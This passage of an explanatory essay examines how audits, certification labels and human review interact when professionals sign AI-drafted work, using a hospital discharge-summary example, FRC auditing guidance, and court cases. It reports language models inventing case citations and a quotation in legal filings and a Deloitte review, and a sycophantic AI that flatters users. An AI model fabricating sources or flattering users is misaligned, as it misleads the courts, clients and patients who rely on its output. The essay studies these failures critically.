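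An auditor can still test the shortcuts. To check the limits on an agent, the auditor could tell it to delete a protected file in a copy of the system and see whether the software blocks the attempt. To check whether plans are reliable, they could compare the plans for a sample of tasks with the logs of what the agent did.

An auditor can also plant bugs in the code and count how many the tests catch. If the tests caught 45 of 50, their catch rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. That rate would apply only to bugs like the planted ones. If nobody had thought to test a patient with two allergies, the agent's code could fail for that patient and still pass every test.

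## How do audits and certificates affect professional judgement and responsibility?

A certificate could make human oversight worse even if everything in it is true. Suppose the hospital's doctors hear that their software provider has passed an audit, so they read the drafts a little less closely and catch 50% of the errors instead of 60%. They would then miss 100 of the 200 wrong drafts each month instead of 80, even though the model had not changed.

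This is plausible because people can read more into an official mark than it certifies. According to epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026), a synopsis of a journal article, most clinicians reasonably take a regulatory credential as a sign of rigorous evaluation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised almost 1,400 AI-enabled devices in the period the article examined. For almost all of them, the evidence concerned accuracy or another proxy for patient benefit, not whether patients did better.

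### Experiments on certification labels

Most experiments on AI certificates ask members of the public how they feel about a labelled system. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Labels raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but that worries about the model's performance were harder to address.

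*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on labels for "trustworthy AI". In the first, 128 people recruited through social media and direct messages saw either a label or no label. Across the three experiments, a simple label increased trust and the intention to use the system, and a label that listed the principles behind it had a stronger effect. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled ones less. A provider without a certificate could therefore lose customers to a certified competitor whose model makes more mistakes.

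Other researchers have found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, although trust did rise among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, a 2025 paper on automated investment advice, cites one possible reason for such mixed results, a "tipping point" above which a system already seems so trustworthy that a label adds nothing. If that is right, a certificate might affect doctors most when the software is new to them.

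### Trust ratings are not catch rates

These experiments measured what people thought of an AI system or whether they intended to use it, not how carefully they checked its outputs. Ratings can change while behaviour stays much the same.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people were shown a sycophantic AI system, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. Some people saw no label, and the rest saw one of three warnings. The two more specific warnings lowered trust in the system by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, but the labels had limited effect on how far its advice influenced people. A certificate might likewise raise doctors' opinion of the software without much changing how they read its drafts.

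One experiment came closer to measuring checking by asking people to rate their own vigilance. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, describes how 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. Before they started, those who believed the system was certified rated their trust in it at 3.53 on average, compared with 3.19 for an uncertified system. They rated their own vigilance slightly lower, at 3.67 compared with 3.87. After people had used the system, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either rating, and the system's reliability mattered most. People were more disappointed when a certified system performed badly than when an uncertified one did, and this disappointment reduced their trust.

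The certificate also helped people use unreliable systems, because they followed those systems' correct advice more often. But people who accepted more advice of every kind would also follow more correct advice, and the hospital's catch rate depends on how often doctors reject incorrect advice. The participants could discover the system's reliability for themselves. A hospital doctor who never learns which signed summaries were wrong gets much less feedback, so a certificate's early effect might last longer.

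It is therefore reasonable to suspect that certificates reduce vigilance at first, but there is little evidence on how many more errors this causes professionals to miss. A hospital could measure this by telling a random half of its doctors about the certificate and planting errors in everyone's drafts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of errors caught, it would need about 390 planted errors in each group, which would take about 16 months at 50 a month across both groups.

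### Responsibility stays with the person who signs

A certificate usually does not change who is responsible for a result, whether or not it changes how people check it. International auditing standards make the auditor solely responsible for the audit opinion, and using an outside expert's work does not reduce that responsibility. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis, and neither this rule nor the auditing one makes an exception for software.

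Liability is less settled in medicine. Sánchez explains that malpractice law judges doctors against the customary standard of care, and medicine does not yet have an established custom for using AI. A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one.

Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The regulator of British doctors has also received referrals about the misuse of AI. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to have a better reason than that the system produced it. The software's certification would also be a poor reason, because it applies equally whether the recommendation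 is right or wrong.

### The Financial Reporting Council's guidance

Auditors of company accounts now face this problem in their own work. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, has published guidance for audit firms that build tools with language models. FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) divides the risks to audit quality into three groups:

- **Deficient output.** The tool invents, omits or distorts information, reasons badly or contradicts itself. The cause may lie in what it received, such as last year's memo with facts that are no longer true.
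- **Misuse of output.** The output is sound, but someone misreads it. An auditor might use a tool that finds leases in contracts, take its summary as complete, and overlook other obligations in the same contracts.
- **Non-compliant methodology.** The firm's own rules permit a use that fails to meet auditing standards. For example, a tool might read every contract instead of a sample but give weaker evidence about each one, and the firm might overstate how much that evidence proves.

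All three could happen at the hospital. A draft could omit an allergy, a family doctor could mistake a correct summary for the full medical record, or hospital policy could let doctors sign without opening the notes. Reducing the model's error rate would help only with the omitted allergy.

The FRC then describes four kinds of mitigation. Designers can break a task into smaller steps, make the tool cite its sources, or have a second model critique the first one's output. The firm can certify the tool for a particular use, which includes testing it on ordinary cases, unusual cases and known weaknesses. The firm can also train staff and restrict when and how they use the tool. Finally, people can review the outputs and, for agents, approve the next step at set control points.

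"Certify" here means the firm approves the tool for its own staff. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, that is a first-party check, not certification. It examines the tool's use more directly than a management-system certificate does, because it covers one tool in one use and includes tests of the tool's outputs. The FRC says that third-party assurance may be valuable but that the firm may still run its own tests. A firm may also recertify a tool after a material update, a change of use or signs of poor performance.

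A reviewer should judge whether an output is suitable for its purpose, complete, accurate, and consistent both internally and with what the reviewer knows about the company. The reviewer needs enough expertise to do this, and may need to form an independent view first. For example, a reviewer could list the company's main risks before looking at the tool's list.

In one example from the guidance, a tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, numbering each passage and citing those numbers in its summary. The auditor must still read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. If the summary contradicts what the auditor knew or affects the assessment of risk, the auditor examines the cited passages more closely.

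Another example involves less checking. A tool scores contracts for the risk that the company has recorded revenue wrongly. The auditor checks whether the results fit with what they know of the company, but not how the tool classified each contract. They then test the high-scoring contracts themselves. The main danger is that a risky contract gets a low score, so the FRC wants auditors to watch for signs that the tool has misjudged the lower-scoring ones.

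According to the FRC, good test results and training may justify lighter review. A firm can also tolerate more errors from a tool if people will read the source documents. In the board-minutes example, the firm would have tolerated fewer errors if the auditor had not been required to read the minutes.

This is sensible if the firm makes both decisions together. If different teams make them, each may rely on the other. The hospital's software team could accept a 2% error rate because doctors read every draft, while managers cut the reading time because the software passed its tests.

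The FRC's guidance sets no maximum error rate and leaves most such choices to professional judgement. The FRC says this is because many outputs need qualitative assessment and the acceptable number of errors depends on how auditors use the output. But unless a firm has set its own limit, an outsider can check only that it gave reasons for its choice.

### Invented citations in court and in a government report

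Courts can penalise professionals who don't check AI output at all. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. The judge held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate, but did not object to the use of AI in itself.

Relying on another person is no excuse either. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator.

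By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected hundreds of court cases worldwide involving material invented by AI. In many of them, the material came from people representing themselves, not from lawyers. The collection doesn't measure how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI, and it includes a case only after somebody notices the problem.

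The same failure has occurred in assurance work. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte Australia wrote an assurance review of the Australian government's system for automating penalties for people on unemployment benefits, at a cost of about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that a language model had been used, and refunded the final instalment of its fee. The government department said the review's findings and recommendations had not changed.

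The refund compensated the client but did not prevent the errors, which an outside reader found after publication. Deloitte's name on the cover had given readers a reason to trust the references, much as a doctor's signature does for a discharge summary.

It is fair to hold the signers responsible in these cases because they could easily have prevented the errors. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute or two that a case does not exist. It is harder to defend blaming a reviewer who had too little time or no practical way to find the error.

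### Green's argument and Elish's "moral crumple zone"

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, because they follow an algorithm's wrong advice, override its right advice and struggle to tell the two apart. He also argues that the policies can do harm by giving agencies a reason to adopt flawed systems, on the grounds that a person will catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, attention falls on that person instead of the agency that chose the system or the company that built it.

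Some evidence suggests that a person's presence makes AI more acceptable. NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, describes an experiment that asked 3,000 American adults to imagine that an AI system had diagnosed their rash. Participants compared two versions of the visit, which differed in whether a clinician was present, how accurate the system was, who had vetted it and what data it had learned from. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), apparently about the same experiment, reports that accuracy mattered most. A clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit, and FDA approval or certification by health authorities also raised confidence.

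Patients are right to prefer a clinician who can catch errors, but they may expect more than the clinician can do. In-Mind points out that patients may expect a doctor to explain an AI diagnosis that the doctor does not understand either. They may also expect to be able to challenge a decision through a doctor who has no authority to change it.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and its makers, despite having had little control over what happened. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both stressed the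 operators' mistakes, although confusing instruments or a sudden handover from the autopilot had contributed to those mistakes.

A person can be partly to blame for an accident and still receive too much of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a show on a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, whose engineers had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever the software was driving. The driver could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, but Uber had also designed a job that required staying alert for hours with almost nothing to do.

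The hospital could unintentionally put its doctors in a crumple zone, where they take the blame for failures they had little control over. Suppose managers allow two minutes to review each draft, and doctors catch 20% of the errors in that time. Each month, 160 summaries containing the model's errors would go out under the signatures of doctors who chose neither the model nor the time limit. An auditor who checked only that every summary was signed would produce evidence against the doctors and none about the time limit.

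### The case for keeping human review

One reply to Green is that human review sometimes works well, as in the Swedish mammography trial. Another example is a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation in those cases. In-Mind lists this study among the promising examples of human oversight.

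The hotline staff had information besides the score and the authority to overrule it. Green's evidence that people often fail is therefore a reason to check whether they have what they need, not proof that they must fail. The hospital can link doses to the notes, allow more time and plant errors to measure whether the catch rate improves.

Removing review also has drawbacks. At a catch rate of 60%, ending the hospital's review would raise wrong summaries from 129 to 200 a month. Patients would also lose a person who could answer questions, correct the record and stop using a faulty model. In-Mind criticises the EU AI Act for treating oversight almost entirely as a way to reduce risk and overlooking these other roles. A doctor who catches few errors might still help a patient who wants to dispute a diagnosis, provided the doctor can act on the complaint.

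Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the form of oversight they plan. The public should then be able to review that case. He does not propose simply removing the human reviewers. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do while evidence is missing. Waiting avoids harm from systems that reviewers cannot control, but it also delays systems that would have helped, as the Swedish trial's method did.

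Making each party responsible for what it controls would address much of Elish's concern. The provider would be responsible for the model's error rate and for disclosing its known weaknesses. The hospital would be responsible for choosing the model, setting the time allowed per draft and measuring the catch rate. The doctor would be responsible for reading a draft properly when given the time and information to do so. Existing law does not always divide blame this way, but a hospital could write most of this division into its contracts and policies.

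### Loss of skill

Reviewers need to be able to do the work themselves, and using AI might weaken that ability. Sánchez searched for studies that measured doctors' unassisted performance after they had used AI and found only one, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

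Before the software was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the lower detection rate was still associated with exposure to AI after statistical adjustment.

The doctors may have become less observant without the software to prompt them, but the patients may also have differed. If doctors had started using AI mainly for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, there would have been fewer to find in the others. Sánchez also mentions seasonal and other trends, and calls the result an early signal. Three months is too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts.

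Colonoscopy software also helps doctors detect adenomas in more patients when it is on. In a 685-patient trial that Sánchez reviews, it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Using AI routinely could therefore be better for patients overall, even if doctors do somewhat worse when it is off.

The equivalent risk for the hospital is that doctors who no longer write summaries become worse at noticing what is missing from one. Nobody has measured this. The FRC acknowledges that human expertise could erode but leaves the problem outside its guidance, which concerns the quality of individual audits. A hospital could monitor this by having each doctor write a few summaries a month without the model and comparing their quality over time.

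### Review workload

AI can produce work faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 software developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted did not rise.

That is encouraging, since a fall in quality might have led to more reverted changes. But if the number of changes doubles and the share reverted stays the same, the number of failures also doubles. A company that used to revert 20 of 1,000 proposed changes a month would now revert 40 of 2,000. The revert rate is weak evidence about how many errors reviewers missed, because a company reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, and it may repair a small fault without reverting anything.

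If the number of reviewers stays the same while output doubles, each change gets half as much of their time. Hospitals could face the same pressure if the model saves each doctor an hour a day and managers fill that hour with more patients. Each doctor would then have more drafts to check and no extra time to do it.

People who expect to save time may also be less inclined to check. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tool for reviewing research papers that requires users to approve its work at three points. After using it for about 15 minutes, 35% of the 63 participants reported high trust in summaries that nobody had checked further. Those who expected to save more time tended to report more trust (a correlation of 0.30). The study recorded opinions after a short trial and did not observe how people checked. Still, requiring approval guarantees only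 that users can check the work, since a tired reviewer can click "approve" without reading it.

### What should change how closely the doctor reads?

The doctor about to sign a summary may have several kinds of assurance evidence. The useful kinds help the doctor decide where errors are likely or which checks someone has already made:

| Evidence | Effect it should have on the doctor's reading |
|---|---|
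| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | None, because the auditors did not have to compare any drafts with notes |
| CE marking | None by itself; the accuracy declared in the instructions is a starting point for the hospital's own tests |
| Error rate from the provider's own tests | Little, until the hospital has tested the model on its own patients |
| Hospital's error rates for different groups | More time on the groups with more errors |
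| Record of the model's typical errors | A specific search for those errors, such as missing allergies |
| New version of the model | Closer reading until the hospital has tested it |
| Proof that a program copies the medicine list exactly | Less time comparing the list with the record, but the same attention to whether the record is right |
| Fluent text or a convincing explanation | None |

A low overall error rate is useful for deciding on staffing and whether to use the model at all. It is a poor reason to skim a particular draft, because the model errs in 11% of drafts for complicated stays and only 1% of drafts for simple ones.

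The hospital could use those figures to catch more errors without any extra time. If doctors spent two minutes on each of the 10,000 drafts, or 333 hours in total, and caught 40% of the errors in both the complicated and the simple drafts, they would catch 80 errors. Spending 11 minutes on each of the 1,000 complicated drafts and one minute on each of the 9,000 simple ones would take the same total time. If they then caught 85% of the errors in the complicated drafts and 30% in the simple ones, they would catch about 120.

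Patients with simple stays would be slightly worse off, because doctors would miss 63 errors in their summaries instead of 54. The hospital's managers should decide openly which patients bear the remaining risk and put that decision in writing, so that a doctor who spends one minute on a simple draft is following hospital policy and does not have to defend the time limit alone.
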